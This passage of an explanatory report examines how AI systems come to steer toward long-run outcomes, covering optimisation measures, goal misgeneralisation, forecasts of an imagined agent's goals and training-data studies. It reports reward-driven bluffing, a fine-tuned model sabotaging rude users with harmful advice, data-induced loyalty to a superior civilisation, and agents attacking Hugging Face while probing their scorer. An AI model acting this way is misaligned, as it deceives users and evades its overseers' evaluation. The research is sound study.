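# What long-run outcomes an AI system steers toward, and how to judge them

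## What it means for an AI system to steer toward an outcome

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on the world makes some futures more likely than others. A program that books flights or trades shares does so in a small way, but a system able to run companies, laboratories or armies could change the world far into the future. Judging such a system in advance means answering three questions. Which long-run states of the universe does it steer toward, meaning which do its actions make more probable? What in the system makes it steer toward them? And how good are they?

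In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport. The passenger doesn't know which turns the driver will take but can predict with some confidence that the car will end up at the airport, because that is where the driver is trying to go. If the passenger had asked for the railway station, the same driver, with the same car and skill, would have ended up there. Whether arriving does the passenger any good is a separate question, since the flight might leave from the city's other airport, and a more skilled driver would then only get the passenger to the wrong airport sooner.

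### Outcomes, objectives and goals

An outcome is a way the world could turn out, described in as much detail as the discussion needs. A room temperature is enough for a thermostat, but an outcome for a system that could reorganise a civilisation may have to be an entire history, including who lived in it and for how long. The final state is the long-run condition of the universe that a system's actions lead to, excluding effects that are later reversed.

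An AI system's objective is the criterion by which it in effect ranks outcomes, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For example, if a company instructs a chatbot to help customers, but the chatbot in practice favours whatever earns high ratings from them, its objective is to earn high ratings.

In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can have goals. For calculators and compilers, he accepts the common objection that only the operator has goals. He cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. Levine recommends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means describing a system in terms of goals and beliefs when this helps to predict what it will do. The description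 includes beliefs because a system's behaviour depends on them as well as on its goals. In Levine's example, a drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza will set it down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the customer's address.

An objective can be just a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. A utility function also assigns each outcome a number, which a system needs when its actions have uncertain results. Suppose two systems both rank A below B and B below C. The first assigns them utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, and the second assigns 0, 0.1 and 1. Each can choose either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The first system chooses B and the second chooses the toss, although their rankings are identical.

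The classical reason for expecting such numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. It has four conditions:

- the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- its preferences contain no cycles;
- small changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals;
- mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

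An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit (replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged). The theorem does not guarantee that a given AI system meets the conditions.

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach something else. A driver who stops for petrol on the way to a destination, for example, is pursuing an instrumental goal. Observers can sometimes recognise instrumental goals without knowing anything about the final one. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines finding alien machinery in space with superconducting cables that carry large currents. Even without knowing what the electricity was for, a human engineer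 could see that the cables were an excellent way to move it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom formalised the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any degree of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version. He first shows that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. His theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its reward is defined separately, so a designer could replace it without changing the rest of the mathematics.

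The "almost" covers some real exceptions. A system too simple to represent a tax code cannot aim to reform one, and a capable system whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay capable. A moral realist (someone who holds that facts about right and wrong exist independently of what anyone thinks) may reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover those facts and act on them. That reply depends on the further premise that knowing a moral fact moves every possible mind to act on it, which defenders of the thesis deny. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not how probable they are, so a person could accept it while believing that current methods produce only benign ones.

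The need for accuracy pushes capable systems toward the same predictions, but no comparable pressure pushes them to steer toward the same outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, describes systems that learn to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Almost any system that becomes good at this will predict blue, grey or black and never plaid, whatever technology its makers used, because predicting plaid would make it less accurate. But two systems that predict equally well can steer toward different outcomes, just as two drivers with equally accurate maps can head for different places.

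### What determines a mind's effects

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), asks "What determines a mind's effects?" in an essay published as tsvibt (2023). He first defines a mind's effects as every difference between the cosmos as it is and as it would have been without that mind, then narrows the question.

A stronger AI system has larger effects, but we can't infer their direction from its strength. Two equally powerful systems with opposed objectives would push the world in opposite directions. Most public measurements of AI, such as benchmark scores, are of strength.

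Benson-Tilsen also separates lasting effects from reversible ones. A mind changes the world as it pursues instrumental goals, but it may later undo those changes. A driver may head north for half a mile to join a motorway going south, and an observer who extrapolated from that half mile would be badly wrong about the destination. The fuel burned on the way, however, is permanently gone. Lasting effects of instrumental steps therefore belong to the final state, even if the objective is indifferent to them. In this sense the driver steers toward a world with less petrol, and a system that levelled a valley to make room for its computers, and never restored it, would have steered toward a world without the valley.

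A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay doubted that "reversible" and "final" have a clear meaning, partly because everything may end in disorder whatever any mind does. One reply was that the notion of reversibility does need more work, but that the obvious intuition deserves trust until someone refutes it. A fairly simple fix is to treat outcomes as whole histories. A thousand good centuries followed by the heat death of the universe then differ from a thousand bad ones with the same end, and "final" need only mean that no later event cancels the difference.

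The word "determines" is harder to define. Benson-Tilsen looks for an element of the mind such that, if it were different, the mind's effects would be different. The element should be small compared with the whole mind but settle most of its lasting effects, and people should be able to know that it does. They should also be able to specify it in terms they care about, which probably rules out individual neurons or transistors. The element should be small because it is true but unhelpful to say that every transistor in the machine, together with all the data it receives, determines its effects. Benson-Tilsen compares that answer to handing over a computer when asked where in it the addition happens. People need to know what determines the effects because they can't rely on running the system, seeing what it does and adjusting it. Programmers cannot check every case even for a function that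 sorts lists, and the long-run future of the universe happens only once.

In a follow-up, *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), Benson-Tilsen calls such an element a rudder. His standard example is the utility function of an idealised, all-powerful agent. If the function is replaced, the agent brings about whichever world the new one scores highest. The function has this effect only because the rest of the agent turns scores into action, using a model of the world to predict each plan's consequences and a procedure to search among plans. Without that machinery it would be "just an inscription on a box labeled 'utility function'". He doubts that every mind has a rudder and thinks that humans do not have one, at least not yet. A mind's direction might instead come from something like parliamentary deliberation among its parts, or from self-reinforcing tendencies, in which case there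 would be no compact element to find or set.

If we define an AI system's objective as the criterion by which it in effect ranks outcomes, the objective need not be located in any particular part of the system. It can be a regularity in what the system brings about. But a designer who wants to change which outcomes the system steers toward needs a part that can be adjusted to do so. Whether present AI systems contain such a part is a question about their internals, which no definition can answer.

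### Measuring how strongly a system steers

To steer, or to optimise, is to make outcomes that rank high on some ordering more probable than they would otherwise be. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains on the order of 10^29 atoms. Only an extremely small fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms would give a working car, so producing a Corolla took optimisation even though it is not the best possible car. The smaller that fraction is, the more optimisation it takes to produce one of those arrangements.

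His measure needs an ordering of outcomes and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible states. A system that reaches the 4th best has hit a target containing 4 of the 1,024 states, or 1 in 256, which is 8 bits. Reaching the best state scores 10 bits, the 512th best scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0. Each additional bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. A state drawn at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a score of one or two bits is no sign of steering.

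The measure uses only the ranking of states. The second-best of the 1,024 states scores 9 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly worthless, so a system can score high and still have a large regret, which is the value of the best reachable outcome minus the value of the one reached. The measure also fails where no consistent ranking exists. Yudkowsky gives a case from evolutionary biology in which one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first, so a population cycling through them never gets closer to any outcome.

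A commenter on the essay objected that the measure ignores efficiency. A search through every possibility always finds the best one, so it gets the top score however long it takes. Yudkowsky responds by distinguishing optimising power, which depends only on the result, from intelligence, which is that power divided by the resources the system used. Power is the relevant quantity for where the world ends up, because a system can reach its target even if it wastes resources.

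A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) raised a sharper objection. Yudkowsky had written that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser. The commenter pointed out that this depends on what optimisers usually achieve. If any optimiser in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against the presence of one, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right. Bits measure how small a target the world has landed in, and inferring a cause from them requires further assumptions, such as how much an optimiser would have achieved.

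Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines the system instead of the result. It describes an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. A marble in a bowl is an optimising system because it rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it up the side. A crew building a house is a far more impressive example, because if someone steals the bricks, the crew orders more. Systems differ in the kinds and sizes of disturbance they can absorb.

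Levine uses a thermostat to show how narrow this robustness can be. A thermostat can keep a room warm when a window is open. But if its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of the heater, it will cool the room further every time the temperature falls. To keep succeeding after such rewirings, an agent would need some model of which mechanism does what. This matters for long-run outcomes because a system that reaches its target only while its surroundings stay fixed is unlikely to reach it over centuries.

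Some readers suspect that Flint's definition is too broad because it includes marbles. The research group Dovetail tends to accept such cases, counting simple attractors as optimisers and regarding agents as the more interesting class. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* notes that no formal definition has won general acceptance. Dovetail's researchers list the bottle cap as a harder case. Screwing a cap on a bottle of water confines the water to the bottle when it could otherwise go almost anywhere, yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimiser. Flint's condition about the basin helps exclude the cap, since water that starts outside the bottle shows no tendency to get in.

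### A formal optimiser

Neither account gives the probability that a system of a certain power ends up in a certain state. For that, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser as a mathematical map with three inputs. One is a number k, zero or greater, for optimising power. Another is a value function g, which gives each state of the world a number and plays the part of the objective. The last is a starting distribution p over states, which leaves no region of possible states without some probability. The output is a new distribution over states, and it has to satisfy four conditions:

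- at k = 0 the output is p itself, so a system without power changes nothing;
- as k grows, the expected value of g never falls;
- as k goes to infinity, the probability that g exceeds any level short of its upper limit goes to 1;
- as k goes to infinity, the expected value of g approaches that upper limit.

The last two conditions are equivalent when the value function is bounded, but they can differ when it is unbounded. For example, at power n, a map could give probability 1/2^n to a state worth 4^n and the remaining probability to a state worth 0. As n increases, the expected value, 2^n, grows without limit, while the probability of ending up with nothing approaches 1. Cross and colleagues exclude such maps from the definition, and note that philosophers disagree about whether a coherent system of values must accept such gambles.

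Their main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. For a finite set of states, the probability of state x at power k is

p(x) · exp(k · g(x)) ÷ the sum of p(y) · exp(k · g(y)) over all states y

The formula multiplies each state's starting probability by an exponential factor that grows with the state's value, then divides by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a world might have one state of value 1 with a starting probability of 0.1%, while states of value 0 share the other 99.9%. At k = 5, the factor for the state of value 1 is about 148, and its probability rises to 0.148 ÷ (0.148 + 0.999), or about 13%.

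| Optimising power k | exp(k) | Probability of the valued state | Average bits, with p as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 148 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% | 9.5 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 99.97% | 10.0 |

The last column applies Yudkowsky's measure to the same numbers. Reaching the valued state counts as log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and any other result counts as zero. Most of the change happens in the middle of the table, because for a Boltzmann optimiser the expected value of g rises with k at a rate equal to the variance of g, which is largest when the two results are equally likely. An observer who saw only k = 0 and k = 1 would find that the system had barely changed the world and might conclude that its objective hardly mattered.

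Moderately and extremely powerful systems can end up in different states under the same objective. Suppose that a state of value 0.9 starts with probability 1%, a state of value 1 starts with probability 0.001%, and everything else has value 0. At k = 10 the system ends up in the state of value 0.9 about 98.5% of the time, because that state started out a thousand times more probable than the state of value 1. The state of value 1 becomes the more probable of the two only at about k = 69, and at k = 100 it has about 96% of the probability. The behaviour of a moderately powerful system is therefore weak evidence about which states the same objective favours in the limit of extreme power.

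Under this definition, g does not determine which state the world ends in if several states tie for the highest value. A Boltzmann optimiser divides the probability among the tied states in proportion to their starting probabilities, while another map that satisfies all four conditions puts all the probability on one of them as soon as k is above zero. The definition also treats k and g as separate inputs, so any power k can go with any measurable value function g. The model therefore assumes the orthogonality thesis, and the results that Cross and colleagues derive from it about when an almost correct objective ends in disaster cannot count as evidence for the thesis.

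The model also leaves out actions, beliefs and plans, and in it a powerful system can move probability toward any state. Real systems face physical limits and have mistaken beliefs about the world. The simplification is reasonable for asking what an objective favours in the limit, but poor for forecasting what a particular system will do next year.

### Baselines and trivial objectives

Each of these measures compares the world with a baseline, which is partly chosen by the person measuring. Suppose a heating system holds a room between 19 and 21 °C. If the baseline treats all temperatures from −20 to 40 °C as equally likely, the target is 2 degrees out of 60 and the system exerts 4.9 bits. If the baseline is the same room without heating, the result depends on the season, even though the heated room stays in the same range. In a mild June, the unheated room might be in that range half the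 time, which gives 1 bit. In a cold January, it might be there one hour in a thousand, which gives 10 bits.

Benson-Tilsen's definition of effects suggests using the world without the system as the baseline. This works better than using the observer's expectations, because someone who knows that the heating works already expects 20 °C and would have to conclude that the heating does nothing. The comparison still depends on what we assume takes the system's place. If a company withdraws an AI system, a competitor may supply a similar one the next day. Compared with that world, the first system has almost no effect on the future, but compared with a world with no such systems, it may have an enormous one. Both comparisons are legitimate, the first for judging one company's decision and the second for judging the technology.

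A baseline has to be stated, but the other difficulty is easier to overlook. For any result, some preference ordering ranks it highest, so an observer can always claim afterward that the system was steering toward it. By that reasoning, even a stone lying in a field is steering toward lying there. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the comments on *Optimization*, where he pointed out that any behaviour is optimal for some preferences unless something restricts which preferences an observer may attribute. He added that this causes surprisingly little trouble in practice.

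Yudkowsky replies that attributing an objective to a system is worthwhile when describing the objective and the system's power shortens the total description of what the system goes on to do. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a coin tossed 30 times with a random-looking result. A mind might have wanted exactly that sequence, but specifying the wanted sequence takes 30 bits, as does reporting the result directly, so the hypothesis doesn't shorten the description. A chess program that plays 100 games is different. An observer who gives it even odds in each game needs 100 bits to report which games it won. Stating that it plays to win, and plays far better than its opponents, takes one short sentence and removes the need for nearly all of those bits. The statement also helps the observer predict the next game, which the list of results does not.

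Yudkowsky requires not only that a description in terms of goals be short, but also that no description without goals be equally good. A coin that always lands heads has a very compressible record, but "the coin wants to land heads" compresses it no better than "the coin always lands heads". Goals become useful for describing a system when an observer can interfere with it in ways that make its intermediate steps unpredictable and yet can still predict a narrow final result. If a road to the airport is blocked, a driver going there will change route, but the observer can still safely predict that the driver will end up at the airport. Flint's robustness is therefore also a reason to believe that a system has an objective at all.

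Several objectives may pass this test equally well. Levine notes that the same behaviour can fit many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so without further assumptions nobody can recover both from behaviour alone. The pizza drone over the highway could have a good goal and a bad map, or an accurate map and the goal of causing a crash. To find out which, someone would have to correct the map and see where the drone goes next, because more flights of the same kind would fit both explanations.

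## How a trained system comes to have an objective

Developers shape the objective of a modern AI system indirectly, through training. They describe the behaviour they want, reward something measurable during training, and get a network with whatever dispositions earned the reward. The resulting objective can differ from the description, from the reward and from what the developers intended.

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in two stages, and no one writes a goal into them at either stage. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of a text, using vast amounts of writing from the internet. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They give it sample answers to imitate, or they let it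 attempt tasks, score each attempt and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

### Where the steps come apart

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, follows these steps for Agent-3, an imagined system in the AI 2027 scenario, which he co-wrote. He points out that even a thousand-page specification would leave gaps. Most legal codes are longer and better tested, and judges still disagree in good faith about new cases. The instruction "always be honest" does not settle whether it forbids white lies, true statements that mislead, or lies that prevent imminent harm. Developers also disagree with one another, and they may leave out some intentions because stating them would look bad.

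The reward can differ from the specification because a rater, human or automated, can score only what it detects. Suppose a model does not know the answer to a question. It earns 0.3 points for admitting this, 1 point for bluffing with a confident guess that the rater accepts, and nothing for a bluff that the rater catches. If raters accept four bluffs in ten, bluffing earns 0.4 points on average, which is more than the model earns for admitting ignorance. Training then makes bluffing more likely, even though the specification requires honesty.

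Following one part of a specification can also reduce the reward a model gets for following another. For example, a model becomes less helpful when it refuses to assist with illegal or unethical schemes, because each refusal leaves a task undone, but not when it refrains from threatening users. Kokotajlo expects that in such a case the model may keep following the ban on threats but gradually refuse less.

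Even when the reward matches the intention exactly, the network can learn a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent cleared obstacles as well as before, but it often ran past the coin to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

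Kokotajlo describes a similar experiment with a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right, and the network learned to head for the top-right corner and look for cheese only once it was there. Two other rules, "get the cheese" and "get the cheese if it is in the top right, and otherwise avoid it", would have earned exactly the same reward in training. Since the reward is the same for all three, the rule the network learns depends on which one its design and the training algorithm make easiest to learn. Researchers call this tendency to learn some rules more easily than others the inductive bias, and Kokotajlo considers predicting it more an art than a science.

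The CoinRun agent was tiny by present standards, and today's models train on far more varied tasks, which removes many coincidences as crude as the coin's position. But no training task gives a model real control over a civilisation. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every training task and differ only in what a system with that much power would do, the reward cannot have determined which one the model learned.

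### The candidate objectives

Kokotajlo asks which objectives a system like Agent-3 would end up with. Agent-3 can do the work of a human research engineer. Its developers spend about 95% of their research effort and computing for experiments on making it more capable, and automated systems do nearly all the scoring.

A trained system might adopt the goals in its written specification. The specification directly affects training, because an automated rater reads it before scoring an attempt. The main objection is that whenever following the specification lowers reward, training changes the weights until the model stops following it.

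A capable model can also tell what its developers meant, at least as well as a human could, and it might follow their intentions where the text has consequences nobody wanted. But a model can understand an intention without adopting it as a goal. The intentions of several hundred employees are also vaguer than a document, and they affect training only through the text.

Kokotajlo thinks the objective is more likely to be a distorted version of the specification or of the developers' intentions. Suppose the specification requires Agent-3 to act in the best interests of humanity, and Agent-3 concludes during a coding task that humanity would be better off if AI progress slowed down. Thinking about this takes time away from the task, and developers who notice a protest in the logs will probably treat it as a bug. Training therefore favours the convenient belief that finishing the task is what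 humanity needs. The model still follows the specification in some sense, but not as its developers wanted. However, it is unclear why a model whose goals had gone wrong would still frame them in the specification's terms.

Reward itself is another candidate. Any other goal will sometimes cost a model reward, and each time it does, training pushes the model a little closer to caring about reward alone. Kokotajlo lists several replies:

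- such conflicts may be rare, and training has only a finite number of steps;
- most people do not devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems, though heroin addicts come close;
- a safety team could expose the goal by offering the model a large reward for something that plainly violates the specification;
- reward does not determine what a model does in situations unlike any in training.

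A model whose objective is reward also differs from one that does whatever would have earned reward in training. If both could edit the program that scores them, the first would have a reason to do so, while the second might carry on with its work.

A proxy is something that correlates with reward in training but not elsewhere, such as reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. If Agent-3 spent its early training on computer games, it might develop a lasting goal of making score counters go up, and a counter added to its office chat program would then distract it from its work. Some proxies are useful for almost any task, including knowledge, resources and an aversion to getting stuck in repetitive situations, and training might turn these from instrumental goals into final ones. Human evolution is a precedent, since natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet many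 people care more about reputation, career or honesty than about having descendants. The counterargument is that the goals in the specification are also good proxies for reward, so a network could just as easily learn those.

Kokotajlo's remaining category covers all other goals. A model might take its goals from science fiction about AI that it read in pretraining, reach them by philosophical reasoning, or discover an objective morality and obey it. It might also acquire whatever long-run goal is simplest to learn, because almost any long-run goal would give it a reason to perform well in training. Most possible goals fall into this category, but it is hard to explain why a model would acquire any particular one.

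Several of these could be true together, in two ways. Under a weighted mixture, the system always trades its goals off against each other, like a person who builds a career and gives 10% of their income to charity. Under a conditional mixture, it pursues different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximises profit and gives nothing to disaster relief elsewhere, but would drop everything to help if a disaster struck its own neighbourhood. The difference matters for the final state because every goal in a weighted mixture has at least some influence on it, while a goal in a conditional mixture has none if its condition never arises.

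Kokotajlo and his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely a given kind of objective was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Candidate | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified goals | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
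| Proxies | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Conditional mixture | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted mixture | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The estimates are for one imagined system, and they differ by a factor of ten on reward. But none of the forecasters expects a single clean objective. The first six rows add up to the number of ingredients each forecaster expects, which is 2.6 for Kokotajlo and 2.5 for each of the others.

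### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that they want their models to follow. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting fixed rules, so that a model can act on the intention in cases the text doesn't cover. It also asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical aims, because training may have given the model mistaken values without anyone noticing. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions, in which its own rules come first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then the user's. It also tells models not to pursue certain things as ends in themselves, including self-preservation, the accumulation of resources and revenue for OpenAI.

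Anthropic thus aims at a blend of specified goals and intentions, and OpenAI rules out some of the proxies on Kokotajlo's list. Neither company targets a particular final state of the universe, although Anthropic describes some it wants to avoid, such as a global takeover by AI systems or by a small group of people. Most of what both companies ask for is what Kokotajlo calls principles, which concern properties of an action, such as whether it is honest or breaks a promise, rather than its distant consequences. The long-run effects of a model that followed either document perfectly would depend heavily on what people asked it to do. The documents are good evidence of what the developers intend, but the trained models may not have the same aims.

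### How training text shapes loyalties and views

Two studies from 2026 bear on the idea that models absorb goals from text. In *Story Imprinting*, Cocola, McKinney, Mayne and colleagues (2026) gave finished models a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on short stories about human characters. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 6,000 stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of these stories, the person seeking help insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had a second model play a user in ordinary conversations about topics the stories did not cover. The model trained on these 6,000 stories gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users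 in 0.9% of conversations.

Models also picked up preferences that no character stated. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, on stories whose narrators used a helper's body language to hint that the helper enjoyed working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. The helper gave good advice on both. Afterwards the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time, compared with 16% after stories with the opposite hints and 43% after neutral stories.

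Characters who resembled the assistant influenced the model more than other characters did. In stories that paired helpful characters with dismissive ones, the model adopted a helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and a dismissive character's in about 10%. GPT-4.1 was also more likely to adopt the quirks of characters with ties to elite universities. The researchers added the universities' names after writing the stories, so the only systematic difference was a detail such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup.

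The researchers then used this effect to shift a moral view that bears on long-run outcomes. In 6,000 further stories, one character argues either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. The researchers gave the elite affiliation to characters on one side, to characters on the other, or at random.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers to open questions | Chose the future-focused charity |
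|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Affiliations at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Giving the future-focused side the elite affiliation doubled the share of future-focused answers to open questions. The charity results are harder to interpret. Stories that argued evenly for both sides raised the share of future-focused charity choices from 16.3% to 69.2%, a far larger change than any due to the universities, but barely changed the answers to open questions. If the model had held one settled view about future generations, the two measures should have moved together.

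The stories were also much more concentrated than real training data. When Cocola and colleagues mixed them with text like that used in pretraining, the transfer from particular characters weakened substantially, although simple triggered behaviours persisted when mixed with ordinary chat data.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for innocent-looking data that changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They chose eight target behaviours, including siding with a more advanced civilisation over humanity. Their main method is an evolutionary search. A language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, other programs generate about 150 questions and answers from each description, and a small model (1.7 billion parameters) trains on the result. The search keeps descriptions whose data induces the behaviour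 while looking harmless, and a language model then mutates them. This search alone took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs. Together with three other methods, it produced 6,575 datasets that passed a later check by a different judge.

To test for loyalty to humanity, the researchers asked 75 questions, such as whether a wiser civilisation that needs the Earth to survive has a better claim to it. A judge scored each answer from 0, for no tilt toward the other civilisation, to 1, for a clear commitment to it. One successful dataset contained advice on wording a résumé, a four-day itinerary for Tokyo and a story about a golden retriever that finds a tennis ball. After training on it, the small model showed some tilt toward the superior civilisation in 14 of its 75 answers. In one, it called resistance to a morally superior newcomer "a moral failure". Three frontier models examined the dataset and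 chose from a list of the eight behaviours, but none picked this one.

Human experts found the side effects hard to predict too. Across all eight behaviours, 21 machine-learning researchers were right in 63% of trials when naming a behaviour that the data induced, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the effects also appeared in models other than the small one, since 72% of the datasets induced their target behaviour in all five of the other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

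The shift in loyalty was small, however. The model's average score was below 0.06 before training on the résumé-and-Tokyo dataset and 0.095 after. The effects were also somewhat unstable and imprecise. In a follow-up sample of 540 datasets, covering 18 behaviours under a stricter test, only 66% induced their target behaviour again when the researchers repeated the training, and 96% of those also induced at least one other behaviour. The researchers found these datasets by deliberately searching for them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training data has such effects by accident. Ye and colleagues do cite one accidental case, in which Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset on business skills had made the model more dishonest.

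Both studies measured what models say in conversation, and a model that sides with an imaginary civilisation in an answer might not act to help a real one. But the studies do show that a developer can read every line of a training set and still not know which views a model will learn from it, including views about who should inherit the future.

### Near-term aims and final goals

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The incident gives a rare view of what capable systems pursue outside a conversation. In an August 2026 report, the AI evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their own evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

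This is evidence of a near-term aim that no developer intended, and it fits the argument that training pushes models toward caring about their scores, but it does not show what their final goals are. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would study the scorer. So would one that had learned to find out how people measure success before starting any task, or one that wanted a good result so that its developers would trust it with more. Some of the agents may have had no such aim of their own, since, as Levine noted, another agent had given them the goal of attacking. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to see what the agents did when no score was at stake, or when getting a high score meant giving up something else they might want.

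### Many aims or one

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no autonomous goals. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and natural selection eliminated organisms without a drive to do so. A language model has no such history. It produces outputs for people, and in his view it takes its goals from their prompts, along with human values it absorbed from text.

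His contrast with organisms is a good reason to doubt that models have a built-in drive to survive, but prompts cannot be the only source of their aims. No user in the sabotage experiment asked the model for harmful advice. The insult triggered the behaviour, but the disposition to respond that way was already in the weights. The experiment does support the weaker claim that the aims of present models depend on context, since the model sabotaged some rude users and no polite ones. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about people, who may serve their employer's aims at work and an activist group's aims in the evening without weighing one against the other. He adds that in unfamiliar circumstances their goals may lapse or extend in ways that are hard to predict.

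On this view, a present-day model has many aims, each tied to a kind of situation, and no single ranking of the long-run states of the universe. Its lasting effects would depend mostly on which situations people put it in and on any slight bias that recurs across millions of conversations.

One reply is that longer tasks will select for a steadier objective. Suppose a system has a 1% chance in any hour of dropping its task for some other aim. It has a 92% chance of staying on an eight-hour task to the end, but less than a 1% chance of doing so on a 500-hour task. Developers who want systems to carry out projects lasting months therefore have to train away the tendency to switch aims, and the resulting systems will keep to one objective through interruptions and changes of setting.

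That argument establishes only that a system will persist within a task, not that it will have a single objective across all tasks. A building contractor can work single-mindedly on a hospital for a year and then do the same on a prison. A system that had learned to finish whatever its overseers assign would do as well in training on long projects as one with a single objective, but its long-run effects would depend on the assignments. Training would select for a single objective about the far future only if that objective were easier to learn than "finish the assignment" or earned more reward.

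Developers may also get persistence without training for it directly. Only a tiny portion of Agent-3's training consists of week-long tasks, and it can work independently for weeks mostly because it generalises from short ones. If real systems develop this way, training will have tested their aims mainly over minutes or hours. What they pursue over months will then depend on inductive bias, as the CoinRun agent's behaviour did when it ran past the coin.

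## From an objective to a final state of the universe

Suppose an AI system has a known objective that never changes, and enough power to act on it. The long-run outcome then depends on how the objective treats quantity, time, place, conduct and risk. Whether a system that learns and reflects would keep its goals fixed is a separate question.

### Whether more is always better

Some objectives always score higher with more resources. A system that maximises the number of digits of π it has computed can always use another computer. Other objectives can be fully satisfied. Keeping one museum at 20 °C takes a modest supply of power, and more adds nothing. Many objectives lie in between, where each extra unit of resources adds something but less than the unit before.

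The following illustration is the report's own. A system has R units of resources, leaves h units to humans and uses the remaining R − h for its other aims. Under a "proportional" objective, it maximises

0.01 ln h + 0.99 ln(R − h)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. The best division is the one where an extra unit adds as much on either side, so 0.01/h = 0.99/(R − h), which gives h = 0.01R. Under a "fixed-allowance" objective, the system maximises

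10 ln h + (R − h)

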